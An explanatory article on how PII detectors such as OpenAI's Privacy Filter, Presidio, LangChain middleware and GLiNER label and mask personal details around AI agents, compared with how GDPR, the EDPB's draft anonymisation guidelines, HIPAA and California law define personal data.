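# How machine-learned PII detectors separate identifiers from personal data

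## What a PII detector does in front of an AI agent

A PII detector is a program that finds personally identifiable information (PII) in text, such as names, phone numbers, bank accounts and passwords. Companies put one between their records and the AI systems that work on them, to keep details the task does not need out of the model's input, the logs or the answer. Some of those systems are agents, which carry out a task in several steps, reading data and calling tools such as databases and email.

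PII is an engineering category that covers whatever the makers of a given detector built it to find. European data protection law uses a different category, personal data, which the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines as information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A detector classifies text, whereas the legal classification depends on who holds the information, so the same line can be personal data for a company that holds the staff list and anonymous for an outsider who has no realistic way to learn whom it concerns. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data protection regulators, explains this dependence in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026).

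### From text to labelled spans

A PII detector takes plain text, such as a chat message, an email or a database row written out as a string, and returns a list of spans. A span is a continuous stretch of text that the detector has labeled. OpenAI (2026) gives an example in the model card for Privacy Filter, a small detector that anyone can download. Given the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St.", the filter returns two spans. The first runs from character 0 to character 10 and has the label private_person. The second starts at character 20 and has the label private_address. Each span comes with a placeholder, and replacing each span with its placeholder produces "[PRIVATE_PERSON] lives at [PRIVATE_ADDRESS]".

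Some tools also attach a confidence score. Microsoft's open-source *Presidio Anonymizer* uses the score to resolve conflicts between labels. If one rule labels a number as a phone number with a score of 0.7 and another labels it as a US social security number with a score of 0.6, Presidio keeps the phone label. If one span lies inside another, Presidio keeps the longer span, even if its score is lower.

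A detector's label policy, which is its list of categories and the rules for what belongs in each, determines which text gets a label. Privacy Filter has eight categories: people, addresses, emails, phone numbers, URLs, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. Amazon Web Services' *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* lists 31 built-in types for Bedrock Guardrails, from licence plates to Canadian health numbers, and customers can add text patterns for their own codes. LangChain's *PIIMiddleware*, a component for people who build agents, has five: email addresses, credit cards, IP addresses, the hardware addresses of network devices, and URLs. It has no category for names, so a developer who switches on all five and adds nothing else will mask Ben Morgan's email address but leave the name "Ben Morgan" in the text.

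### What happens to a marked span

Privacy Filter only flags possible PII. According to OpenAI, the surrounding system then determines whether to mask, remove, replace or pseudonymise it, raise an alert, or send it to a person for review.

Masking, the swap shown above, is the usual choice. The reader can still tell that a person or an address was mentioned, but not which one. Partial masking keeps a fragment, such as the last four digits of a credit card number. Hashing replaces the value with a short code computed from it. The same value always gives the same code, so an email address that appears in forty records becomes the same code in all forty. LangChain's guide to choosing among these options describes hashing as preserving identity in pseudonymous form and recommends it for analytics and debugging. Presidio also offers encryption, which anyone with the key can reverse.

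Blocking is blunter. AWS's service discards the whole request or response and returns a message that the customer wrote in advance, while LangChain's component raises an error. Some products can also detect PII without intervening. AWS has a mode that reports what the filter found and changes nothing, and UiPath, which makes automation software, lets customers log a detection while the agent keeps running.

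Review by a person is the slow option. OpenAI recommends keeping it available in medical, legal, financial and human resources work.

### Where detectors sit around an agent

In a simple chatbot, a detector can check the user's message and the model's answer. An agent has more places to check because it also sends data to tools and reads what they return. Microsoft's documentation for its Foundry platform lists four checkpoints: user input, tool call, tool response and output. The products differ in how many of the four they cover for PII.

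| Product | User's request | Model's answer | Data sent to a tool | Data returned by a tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | yes | yes | no | no |
| LangChain PIIMiddleware | on by default | off by default | in streamed copies, off by default | off by default |
| Microsoft Foundry agents | preview | preview | preview | preview |
| UiPath agents | optional | optional | optional | optional |

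The last column matters most for company data. Suppose a manager asks an agent to summarise this week's staff tickets. The request contains no PII, but the ticket system then returns names, staff numbers and complaints in response to the agent's query. A detector that checks only the request will find nothing, and the tickets will reach the model unmasked. This happens with LangChain's default settings. The AWS filter does not check tool results either, though it does check the model's final summary.

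Placing the detector before the prompt leaves the company protects against a different reader, the model provider. Privacy Filter can run on the company's own machines, so, as OpenAI points out in its announcement of the model, unfiltered text need not travel to a server for masking. The difficulty is that an agent often needs the real value later. LangChain's *piiRedactionMiddleware*, an older component that the company has since marked as deprecated, shows one way round this:

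1. The user writes a social security number. The software replaces it with a marker that contains a random ID, and stores the pair in a table.
2. The model receives the marker. If it decides to look the person up, it puts the marker into its tool call.
3. Before the tool runs, the software finds the marker, fetches the number from the table and puts it back.

The database gets a number it can search for, which the provider never receives. But LangChain acknowledges that PII may remain in the agent's saved state, application logs and traces, tool inputs and results, and the final answer.

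A company can mask every prompt correctly before it reaches the model and still store the unmasked originals in its logs. When an AWS customer turns on logging of model calls, the log's input field always holds the original request, even if the filter masked the copy sent to the model. Requests that the filter blocked also appear in those logs as plain text, according to AWS's *Create your guardrail*.

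Stored memory raises the same problem over a longer period. Agents keep notes within a task and, in many designs, from one conversation to the next. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), treats both these notes and the system's logs as memory. It warns that a language model shared among several business processes can become a collection point, because its logs gather the prompts from all of them. One way to intervene is to screen data before it is stored. The agent plug-in *prisma-airs-tool-redact* applies pattern rules to each tool output before it enters the session history.

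The AEPD also suggests filtering between the agent's intermediate steps, and its example shows why one setting for the whole task is too coarse. An agent that answers email checks a draft's grammar and then sends it. The grammar check doesn't need the recipient's name, while the sending step needs the name but not the content of the message.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Detectors sometimes miss spans they should mark and sometimes mark spans they should leave alone. Masking text that should have stayed readable is called over-redaction. OpenAI's announcement appears to include a case of it, in an example meant to show the filter working. A colleague's email gives a product's launch date, September 18, 2026, which the masked version replaces with [PRIVATE_DATE]. The model card defines that category as dates that identify a private person, which a launch date hardly does. An agent that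 had to put the launch in a calendar would have no date to enter.

Two standard measures, precision and recall, count false alarms and misses separately. If a test set has 100 spans to find and a detector marks 110, 90 of them correctly, it has produced 20 false alarms and 10 misses.

- Precision is the share of marked spans that were right to mark: 90 / 110 = 0.82.
- Recall is the share of the spans to be found that the detector marked: 90 / 100 = 0.90.
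- F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here comes to 0.86.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. A program that marked every word would have a recall of 1 but very low precision, so its F1 would also be low. F1 doesn't show which error does more harm. A detector with precision 0.90 and recall 0.82 has the same F1 as the first one, 0.86, but it misses 18 spans instead of 10, which is a serious difference if the text is about to leave the company.

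Operators can reduce missed spans by accepting more false alarms, or the reverse. Privacy Filter has settings for marking more and longer spans, which raises recall, or fewer spans, which raises precision. In UiPath, raising the threshold reduces false alarms. OpenAI cautions that both errors can be harmful in sensitive fields, since missing a span may expose someone and marking too much may remove context needed for review or a later decision.

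### Identifiers that are hard to classify

Somebody has to decide what the 100 spans are before any of the three scores can be calculated. That is easy for a full name, which is normally a direct identifier, meaning a value that picks out one person by itself in a given setting. A passport number is also a direct identifier. The international standard ISO 25237, as quoted in the *De-Identification Handbook*, similarly defines one as data that directly identifies a single individual.

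A quasi-identifier is a fact that many people share but that can single out one person when combined with other facts. In the EDPB's example, a street camera shows several people wearing black suits and several people walking dogs, but only one person in a black suit who is walking a dog.

A pseudonymous ID, such as a staff number, is a number or code that stands for a person. Anyone who holds the lookup table can turn it back into a name. A linkable code, such as a cookie or a device code, is a repeated value that shows two records concern the same person or device without naming anyone.

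Regulators classify some of these values differently. The EDPB's draft gives a name, an ID number and a reference code as examples of direct identifiers. In *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?*, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office counts a name as a direct identifier but a unique number that an organisation assigns to someone as an indirect one.

An invented message of the kind an agent might find in a company's ticket system contains all of these types:

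> Employee E-48213, the only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site, opened ticket 4829-1037 from device 7f3a-c2e9. Her manager is Aoife Byrne, a.byrne@example.com.

The manager's name and email address are the easy part. Privacy Filter and the AWS service both have a category for each. The other four pieces are open to dispute:

- **E-48213** is a pseudonymous ID. The personnel department can turn it into a name in seconds, and a stranger cannot. It is missing from AWS's built-in types. LangChain's documentation does include a sample rule for employee numbers, but that rule looks for the letters EMP, a hyphen and six digits, and would pass over this one.
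- **"The only night-shift pharmacist at the Cork site"** consists of quasi-identifiers: a job, a shift and a place. Each is ordinary vocabulary. AWS's address category expressly leaves out a city that appears on its own, so "Cork" would stay. The word that does the damage is "only", and no detector's list has a category for that.
- **4829-1037** is the number of a ticket. One could say it describes a piece of paperwork, or that it leads straight to the woman who opened the ticket. In the email that OpenAI uses as its example, the filter masks a project file number of much the same shape, 4829-1037-5581, as an account number.
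- **7f3a-c2e9** is a linkable code. It names a machine, and the machine may have one user or thirty.

The scores depend on whether the label policy includes the disputed pieces. If the policy covers only names and email addresses, the message has two spans to find, and a detector that marks just those two has a recall of 1. If the policy also covers the four disputed pieces, the same output has a recall of 2 / 6, or 0.33. A detector that marks all six has a precision of 1 under the broad policy and 0.33 under the narrow one.

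## When information counts as personal data in law

The definition of personal data in Article 4(1) of the GDPR mentions names, identification numbers, location data and online identifiers, but only as examples of what can identify someone, so the GDPR has no equivalent of a detector's label policy. In its draft guidelines on anonymisation, the EDPB splits the definition into two questions: whether the information relates to a person and, if so, whether that person is identified or identifiable. If the answer to either is no, the information is anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to it.

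The EDPB opened its draft anonymisation guidelines for comment in July 2026, and the consultation closed on 30 October. No final version appears to exist as of early December, and one may take a while. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), on legitimate interests as a legal ground for using personal data, took 25 months to go from consultation draft to final text. For now, the anonymisation draft is the regulators' proposed reading of the law, while the GDPR and the judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) are binding.

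### How information relates to a person

Information can relate to someone through its content, purpose or effect. An employee record relates to the employee by its content because it describes them. A car's service record describes the car, but if a garage uses it to work out how productive a mechanic was, it relates to the mechanic by its purpose. A link by effect needs no such intention. A taxi company may collect its cars' locations only to plan better routes, but the same data show when a driver takes a break and let the company monitor the driver's performance, so they can relate to the driver by their effect. The EDPB adds that a link by effect requires a concrete possibility that the person will be treated differently because of the data.

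A detector can often pick up a link by content, at least when the text names the employee. Links by purpose and effect depend on what the garage or the taxi company does with its records, which a line such as "brake pads replaced, 3.5 hours" doesn't show. The pharmacist's ticket relates to her by content because she opened it. If the company also uses closing times to rate its help desk, the ticket relates to the technician who closed it as well, even though the message doesn't mention a technician.

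Totals can relate to individuals too. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company surveys its staff and tells each manager only how many people in the team chose each score from 1 to 5. If the whole team took part and nobody gave a score above 3, the manager knows from the totals alone that every member has a critical view of the company's culture.

### What makes a person identifiable

Under the EDPB's reading of the GDPR, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. A name can distinguish someone, and so can a description such as "the one with the northern accent" if only one person in the group has such an accent.

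"Identifiable" is the harder word because it covers people who have not yet been identified. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the GDPR's articles, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means reasonably likely to be used to identify them. PANELFIT's *The GDPR Main Concepts* explains that these means include singling a person out, and that either the controller (the party that decides why and how to use the data) or another person might use them.

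The CJEU's *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016) shows how far that reaches. Breyer had visited public websites of German federal institutions. Most of these sites logged every visit to prevent attacks and help prosecute attackers, recording the page, any search terms, the time, the amount of data transferred and the visitor's IP address. Breyer's address was dynamic, meaning that it changed with each new connection. The websites had the address and the time but not his name, and only his internet provider could match them to a subscriber. Breyer sued to stop the government from storing the addresses after his visits ended.

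A German appeal court ruled partly in his favor, holding that the address was personal data for the website only if the visitor had revealed his identity during the visit, for instance by typing in an email address that contained his name. Both sides appealed, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice referred the question to the CJEU, noting that scholars disagreed about the right test. Under an "objective" test, the address is personal data for the website even if only a third party can identify the visitor. Under a "relative" test, it is personal data for the internet provider but not for a website that would need disproportionate effort to identify the visitor.

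The CJEU accepted that a dynamic IP address does not itself reveal who owns or uses a computer, so the visitor was not an *identified* person. But the legal definition also covers people who can be identified indirectly. The Court therefore concluded that the information need not identify someone by itself, and that no single party has to hold everything needed to identify them. It then considered whether the website was reasonably likely to be able to combine its log with the internet provider's records. That would not be the case if the law prohibited combining them, or if doing so took so much time, money and labour that the risk of identification was insignificant.

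German law did not let the provider give the subscriber's details directly to the website's operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could apparently ask the competent authority to obtain them from the provider. The Court left it to the German judges to verify this, but held that the address was personal data for the operator if it had such a legal route.

The Court answered only for "that provider", which sounds like the relative test. But it accepted a means of identification that depends on two other parties and is available only after an attack, so in practice the ruling is fairly close to the objective test. The case arose under Directive 95/46, the GDPR's predecessor, whose own recital 26 uses almost the same phrase. The EDPB still builds on the ruling.

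A detector with a category for IP addresses would have correctly marked Breyer's address, but only because of the number's format. The Court relied on a procedure in German law, which appears nowhere in the log. Where no such procedure exists, the same log entry might be anonymous for the website.

Data protection rules sometimes permit a company to use personal data, so the label "personal data" does not mean that the company has to hide the value. The court's press release on the case, the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-582/14 Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), opens with the finding that a website operator may have a legitimate interest in storing visitors' data to protect itself against cyberattacks.

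The EDPB's draft expands the Breyer test into a longer list of factors, including how unusual each record is, who can access the data, what other information is available and what it would cost to obtain, and what technology exists or is foreseeable. A company's means of re-identifying people include those it can hire. If a business partner could not re-identify people itself but could easily pay a specialist to do it, the specialist's technique counts.

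The EDPB is sceptical of the common reassurances that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone or that a contract forbids it. Motives change, and identification can happen by accident. A contractual ban can only supplement technical protection, because the parties can revise or ignore it. A legal prohibition, however, normally counts as a barrier unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that people will break it.

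Whether information counts as personal data can also change over time. According to the EDPB, most documented re-identification techniques already run on ordinary computers, and it expects AI agents in particular to reduce the time and cost further. An agent with access to a ticket system and a staff directory could do in one run the matching that would once have taken a person an afternoon.

### The same data in two pairs of hands

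The test depends on the means a holder has to identify someone, so the same data can be personal data for one holder and not for another. In an example from the EDPB, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year in total. An internal report adds that there are six engineers, and that five of them make up the Product Engineering team, which costs €480,000. The sixth engineer's salary must therefore be €70,000. Anyone who can read both reports can work this out, but a reader who has only the published total and no way to get the internal figures cannot.

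Security matters for the same reason. In another example, a media company wants to give a local authority data that can be linked to individuals only with the company's own files. The authority obeys the law and cannot get into those files, so the data are anonymous for it. But the company's network protection is out of date, and hackers have broken into its systems before. If criminals beyond the reach of EU law intercepted the shared data, they could probably steal the matching files too, so the data are not anonymous for them. The company decides to upgrade its security before testing again, which could change the result even if the text of the records stays the same.

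To decide whose perspective counts, the EDPB starts from the people for whom the data are meant to be anonymous. For a press release, these include investigative journalists, who are better at research than the average reader, as the CJEU recognised in OC v Commission. Data can also become personal through sharing. If a company is reasonably likely to hand data to someone who may well be able to identify the people in them, the data become personal for both the company and the recipient, even if the company could never have identified anyone alone.

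Whether data is personal for a processor, meaning a party that handles data on a controller's behalf, depends on whether it is personal for the controller. The EDPB describes an online shop that sends extracts from its customer records to an agency for analysis. The shop decides what the analysis is for and can identify the customers, so the extracts are personal data for the agency too, even if the agency cannot identify anyone itself. If a hospital instead sends a research institute extracts from patient records that do not by themselves identify anyone, and the institute decides independently what to do with them, whether they are personal data for the institute depends on its own means of identifying the patients.

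The EDPB defends the rule mainly by arguing that controllers could otherwise escape the GDPR by outsourcing. Lawyers at Covington find it striking, noting in Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) that EDPS v SRB, the CJEU judgment behind much of the draft, itself concerned data sent to a processor, although the Court could not take that into account. *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, lists the rule among the points where the draft is stricter than many organisations' current practice.

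Suppose a company replaces every staff name in its prompts with a placeholder and sends the text to a model provider that acts as its processor. The provider may have no way to learn who the people are. But if the company can still tell, for instance because its logs hold the original requests, the rule means that the masked prompt remains personal data for both of them. Masking still limits what a leak at the provider would expose. If the provider used the prompts for its own purposes, it would be in the research institute's position for that use.

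### Three criteria for a dataset

For the technical side of the assessment, the EDPB offers three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference.

Data meet **No Record Isolation** if they contain no unique combination of attribute values that relates to a single individual. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPB's Draft Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of a company that removes names and employee numbers from a dataset but keeps department, seniority, type of contract and salary band. If only one part-time director in the legal department falls within a given salary band, the data fail this test. A program could check for this by counting combinations across the whole dataset, but a detector that reads one message at a time cannot.

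According to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard* (2026), data meet the **No Linkage** criterion if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same individual in another dataset. Van Bael & Bellis imagine a retailer that deletes names and email addresses from its list of purchases but keeps the postcode, product category and date. A partner's loyalty programme holds the same three facts next to customers' names. The retailer cannot discover this link by examining its own file, because the matching records are in the partner's file. Answers to an opinion survey are more likely to meet the criterion, provided they contain no demographic details that lead back to a person.

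**No Inference** is the most intricate of the three. Data meet it if they allow no inference that is both specific and meaningful. An inference is specific if it concerns one identified or identifiable individual. It is meaningful if it is liable to affect that person's rights and interests, relies on the data, and could not be drawn from general knowledge or population data alone. For example, one might infer from "Green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. This inference is about Connor, but it comes from a fact about people in general, so the sentence stays anonymous.

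The EDPB gives a more exact version of this in a footnote. Let D be the original dataset, which includes data about a man called John Smith, let D′ be the same dataset without his data, and let A be the anonymisation process. If an inference about Smith works just as well from A(D′) as from A(D), it cannot have come from his data and must have come from data about people who resemble him.

The salary example fails this comparison. Without the sixth engineer's data, the published total falls from €550,000 to €480,000 and the subtraction leaves zero, so the €70,000 result depended on that data. A bank passes if it learns from old loan records which kinds of borrower tend to default and applies the pattern to a new applicant, because the applicant was never in the records.

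Data that meet all three criteria count as anonymous. Data that fail one are not automatically personal, but they need further analysis. If a record is unique, the controller must check whether someone could use it, alone or with linked data, to single out a person. If a record matches one in another dataset, the controller checks what information the match adds. Suppose a medical table contains only each patient's sex, year of birth and shortened postcode, and many patients share each combination. A match with a second table that holds names, or enough extra detail to pick someone out, makes the medical table personal data. Otherwise, the controller tests the combined information against the three criteria again.

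Controllers can assess whether people are identifiable from data in two ways. The contextual approach examines whether each holder of the data could realistically identify someone. The simplified approach ignores differences between holders and assumes that someone will be able to use any available method of identification. It is easier and more cautious, and if the data count as personal under it, the controller can still switch to the contextual approach. But it is not a separate legal standard, and an outsider cannot use it to prove that a company is processing personal data.

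The EDPB warns that the contextual approach can produce "false positives", meaning data that a controller wrongly declares anonymous. Engineers who work on detectors use the term for text wrongly flagged as PII, so the error the EDPB describes is closer to a missed detection.

In many datasets, most people are well hidden but a few are still recognisable. Under the draft, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of re-identification is insignificant for everyone in it. Otherwise, the company has to treat the entire dataset as containing personal data, unless it handles the anonymous and identifiable parts separately. For example, if a detector cleaned 997 of 1,000 tickets perfectly but the other three still identified someone, it would score very well, but the full set of tickets would still fall under the GDPR.

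In another of the EDPB's examples, however, someone tries to infer salaries from a large employer's data and gets one right, but can only guess which one. The technique does not violate the No Inference criterion because it cannot identify anyone with enough confidence.

### Definitions that work by list or by linkability

American health law comes much closer to a label policy. Under the Safe Harbor method in HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, hospitals, insurers and other covered organisations can treat health information as de-identified after removing 18 kinds of identifier. *Other requirements relating to uses and disclosures of protected health information*, in the US government's online federal regulations (eCFR), lists these identifiers, which include names, phone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, device identifiers, IP addresses and fingerprints.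 The organisation must also remove them for the patient's relatives, employers and household members.

Some entries include numerical rules. The first three digits of a US postcode may stay if the area they cover has more than 20,000 inhabitants; otherwise they become 000. Dates connected to a patient keep only the year, and ages over 89 are grouped as "90 or older". A program with the census figures can apply all of these rules, and most of the other entries are things detectors already look for.

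Two parts of Safe Harbor are much harder to automate. The first is the eighteenth entry, which covers any other "unique identifying number, characteristic, or code". HIPAA would not govern an Irish pharmacist's IT ticket, but being the only night-shift pharmacist at a site is a unique characteristic, and a detector would need information about the other pharmacists to recognise it. The second is a separate condition that, even after removing all 18 kinds of identifier, the organisation must have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. A detector cannot determine from the text whether the organisation has that knowledge.

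HIPAA also allows an organisation to rely on an expert's assessment instead of the list. A person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine, and document, that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the information, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. This test is similar to the GDPR's, and its result depends just as much on who receives the information.

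A detector could most closely follow a shorter list in the same regulation, which names 16 kinds of direct identifier to remove from a "limited data set". The list has no catch-all entry, and the data set may keep towns, postcodes and dates. But the data set is still protected health information. The recipient may use it only for research, public health or health care operations, and must agree not to identify or contact the patients. HIPAA relies on this agreement, whereas the EDPB accepts such promises only as a supplement.

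California defines personal information by linkability. The California Legislature's *CA AB874* applies the term to information that identifies, relates to or describes a particular consumer or household, or that is "reasonably capable of being associated with, or could reasonably be linked" to one, directly or indirectly. The statute, as reproduced by the software vendor Spirion, lists examples such as real names, IP addresses and passport numbers, but each counts only if it meets the same linkability test. A detector can copy the list, but whether an item passes the test depends on what other information is available. Because the definition includes households, a record can also qualify without identifying any one member of a family.

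The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its 2010 guide to protecting PII. Its definition covers information that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, as well as any other information that is "linked or linkable" to an individual, such as employment information. This definition is much broader than any product's list of types, so a product sold as a "PII detector" will not cover everything NIST counts as PII.

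Detectors are useful at the start of the GDPR test. The EDPB recommends mapping the data before applying the three criteria, to catch simple cases such as a dataset that contains names, email addresses, phone numbers or social security numbers. A detector can do much of this work, and a correct hit on a customer's email address is normally enough to show that the dataset contains personal data. An empty result leaves the question largely open, because the mechanic's service record, the salary totals and the team survey could all produce one.

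## How a detector decides what counts as PII

Most PII detectors follow one of four designs. Some apply hand-written patterns, some use a classifier trained on a fixed list of labels, some take the label names as input each time they run, and some prompt a large language model with a definition. The design determines how much of the surrounding text can influence a decision and what a company must do to change what the detector counts as PII.

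### Patterns, checksums and context words

Microsoft's Presidio is a collection of recognisers, each of which looks for one type of PII. The simplest kind uses a regular expression, which describes a pattern of characters such as "one letter, a hyphen, five digits". *Customizing Presidio Analyzer* shows how to add a recogniser that finds numbers. Given "I live in 510 Broad st.", that recogniser labels characters 10 to 13 as NUMBER, with a score of 0.5.

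Many unrelated things share a format, so Presidio also uses checksums and context words. A checksum is an arithmetic test that valid numbers pass. For payment cards, it doubles every second digit from the right, then adds up all the resulting digits. The total must be a multiple of 10. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives 30 and passes. Changing the last digit to 2 gives 31, which fails. By default, if a number passes, Presidio raises its score to 1.0, the maximum, whatever words surround it. But about one in ten random numbers also pass, so Presidio can give the maximum score to a 16-digit order number that begins like a payment card number.

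Presidio raises a match's score when context words appear nearby, as "card" might near a card number. Developers can set a minimum score, but the default is 0, according to Microsoft, so Presidio returns even the weakest matches unless someone changes it.

PDF Tools' *Pattern recognizers* describes software in which a setting determines whether a failed checksum rejects a match or only lowers its score. Lowering the score would keep a real card number with a mistyped digit.

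A company can write a pattern for staff numbers such as E-48213 in a few minutes and read it to see exactly what it covers. The pattern would also match E-48213 as the part number of a pump, unless context words and a minimum score separate the two. Names have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with language models trained to recognise names in sentences. Presidio's changelog lists newer components that run neural networks directly, including one for medical text, so Presidio now combines rules and learned models.

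### From token scores to spans

OpenAI released Privacy Filter on 22 April 2026. It began as a small generative language model, which predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. OpenAI replaced the layer that makes these predictions with one that assigns labels, and changed the network so that it uses the text on both sides of each piece. The filter labels a whole document in one pass. It has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only 50 million for each piece of text, because each layer processes the piece with just 4 of its 128 sub-networks.

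The filter first splits the text into tokens, which can be words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The network then produces 33 scores for each token. One score is for background, meaning text to leave alone. The other 32 pair each of the eight categories with each of four boundary tags: begin, inside, end, and single, which is for a span of one token. If "Ben" and "Morgan" are one token each, the correct labels are begin-private_person and end-private_person.

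Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token separately can produce invalid label sequences, such as a name that begins but never ends. Privacy Filter therefore uses constrained Viterbi decoding, which finds the valid sequence with the highest total score. For example, the label after "begin" must be "inside" or "end" in the same category.

Suppose a database field contains only the name "Aoife Byrne", each word is one token, and private_person is the only category. The network might produce these scores, which are invented for illustration:

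| Token | Background | Begin | Inside | End | Single |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoife | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Byrne | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The highest separate scores are "begin" for "Aoife" and "background" for "Byrne", which is not a legal sequence. Of the 25 possible pairs, five are legal:

| Labels for "Aoife" and "Byrne" | Total by default | Total with a background bonus of 0.5 |
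|---|---|---|
| begin, end | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| background, background | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| single, background | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| background, single | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| single, single | 1.3 | 1.3 |

By default, "begin, end" wins and the filter marks the whole name, although "background" had the highest score for "Byrne".

The last column shows what happens when a developer changes a decoding setting. Software Mansion's *Interface*, a documentation page for app developers, lists six such settings, all zero by default. Each adds a bonus or penalty when one kind of label follows another. The table uses backgroundStay, which applies when one background token follows another. Setting it to 0.5 gives "background, background" the highest score, so the filter misses the name.

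The same bonus can also prevent a false alarm, so the setting trades recall for precision. Suppose another field contains "Night Desk", the name of a team, and "begin, end" scores 3.0 against 2.7 for background. By default, the filter marks the team's name as a person's. The bonus raises the background score to 3.2, so the name stays readable.

The other five settings control how readily a span starts, continues or ends, and how readily another span follows it directly. None of them can add a category. A developer can make the filter mark names and account numbers more readily, but the filter has no score for job titles that a bonus could raise.

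### How far context can reach

Privacy Filter accepts up to 128,000 tokens at once, but each label depends on only a small part of a text that long. In one layer of the network, a token takes in information from up to 128 tokens on either side. In the next layer, those neighbours already carry information from 128 tokens further out, so the reach grows to 256. Each layer adds another 128:

Maximum reach = 8 layers × 128 tokens = 1,024 tokens in each direction

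The version of the filter in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, applies this window in every layer, as the calculation assumes. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports an average of 1.4 tokens per word on a set of test texts, so 1,024 tokens is about 730 words in English.

The limit matters when an agent receives a long table as plain text. If the heading "employee number" appears only at the top, it cannot affect the scores of a row 2,000 tokens below. The decoder cannot connect the heading to that row either, because its rules and bonuses link only neighbouring labels.

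Even within the 1,024-token limit, distant clues have less effect. OpenAI tested the filter on conversations in which someone says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew. OpenAI thinks the training data probably contained too few examples of this kind. More examples might help within the limit, but not beyond it.

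### How Privacy Filter learned what to leave alone

Six of the eight labels begin with "private", and their definitions depend on that word. A phone number counts if it is associated with a private person, and a web or IP address counts if it identifies one or is meant for a private audience. OpenAI presents the distinction between public and private information as an advantage over format rules. PII Eraser, which sells a competing detector, calls this distinction a minefield in *A Look at OpenAI's Privacy Filter* and asks whether an employee's name, or a lawyer's name in a contract, is private.

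The account_number category has no such condition. It covers credit cards, bank accounts and any "other account identifier", so its limits are unclear. When OpenAI tested the filter on PII-Masking-300k, a public collection of synthetic texts with its own labels, it counted passport, tax, driving licence and document numbers as account numbers. On that reading, a ticket number might also belong in the category.

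In practice, training examples determine what a detector counts as PII. OpenAI trained Privacy Filter on a mixture of public and synthetic texts. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled the public texts that lacked labels, using two output formats and two levels of reasoning effort. To make synthetic examples, OpenAI varied the formats of sensitive values and inserted them into natural sentences. Automatic checks removed examples in which the intended value was missing or an unintended one had appeared. Privacy Filter therefore learned part of the boundary between PII and background by imitating another model's judgement.

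A detector can learn its annotator's omissions in the same way. *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (Graehl, 2026) describes a detector trained partly on 1,652 texts annotated by Gemma 4, an open model that marked only about 80% as much as a stronger annotator. When training treated the text Gemma left unmarked as background, the detector learned to leave similar text unmarked. Ignoring those unmarked tokens during training raised character-level recall by 2.8 percentage points and lowered precision by only 0.3.

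Privacy Filter leaves some details readable by design. OpenAI writes that the training policy prioritises personal identifiers and often preserves "context that is not strongly person-linked", and that some users may want to change this. The policy makes sense for a tool whose output someone still has to read, but it departs from the legal test, under which several weak links can together identify a person. "Night-shift", "pharmacist" and "Cork" are each weakly linked to the woman who opened the ticket, and a filter that follows OpenAI's policy would tend to leave all three.

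### Labels supplied at run time

GLiNER is a family of models that receive the label names together with the text. The network converts each label and each candidate stretch of words into numbers, then scores how well they match. In the example from NVIDIA's *GLiNER-PII Model Overview* (2025), a customer who cannot log in gives a username, a phone number and an email address. The developer supplies the labels "email", "phone_number" and "user_name" and a minimum score of 0.5, and the model returns all three values with their positions. The developer can leave usernames readable by removing "user_name" from the list.

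An agent could use a different list of categories at each step. The Spanish regulator gives the example of an agent that checks an email's grammar and then sends it. The developer could include names in the list for the grammar check and leave them out for sending. The software around Privacy Filter could do the same by ignoring some of its labels, but only GLiNER lets the developer ask for a category that was not on the original list.

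NVIDIA trained GLiNER-PII on Nemotron-PII, a synthetic dataset of 100,000 records, half for training and half for testing. Steier, Manoel and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nemotron PII* how they filled templates with realistic values for invented people and used language models to write free text around them. The software recorded the labels as it generated the records, so nobody had to search finished texts for PII. Each label therefore gives the type of value the software was generating, so a value labeled employee_id is one it generated as an employee number.

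The Nemotron label list is much longer than Privacy Filter's. OpenMed's *privacy-filter-nemotron-v2*, a detector that uses it, has 55 labels, including employee_id, customer_id, unique_id, device_identifier and http_cookie, as well as facts about people such as occupation, employment_status, education_level and blood_type. The labels do not distinguish private from public information. Nemotron also has a label for any date, so a detector following its policy would correctly mark the product launch date in OpenAI's example email.

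A longer list of labels doesn't necessarily have clearer definitions. NVIDIA's *PII Replacement* documentation for NeMo Platform defines employee_id as "Employee identifiers" and a similar catch-all label as "Generic unique IDs". Neither definition makes clear whether a ticket number belongs to the person who opened the ticket.

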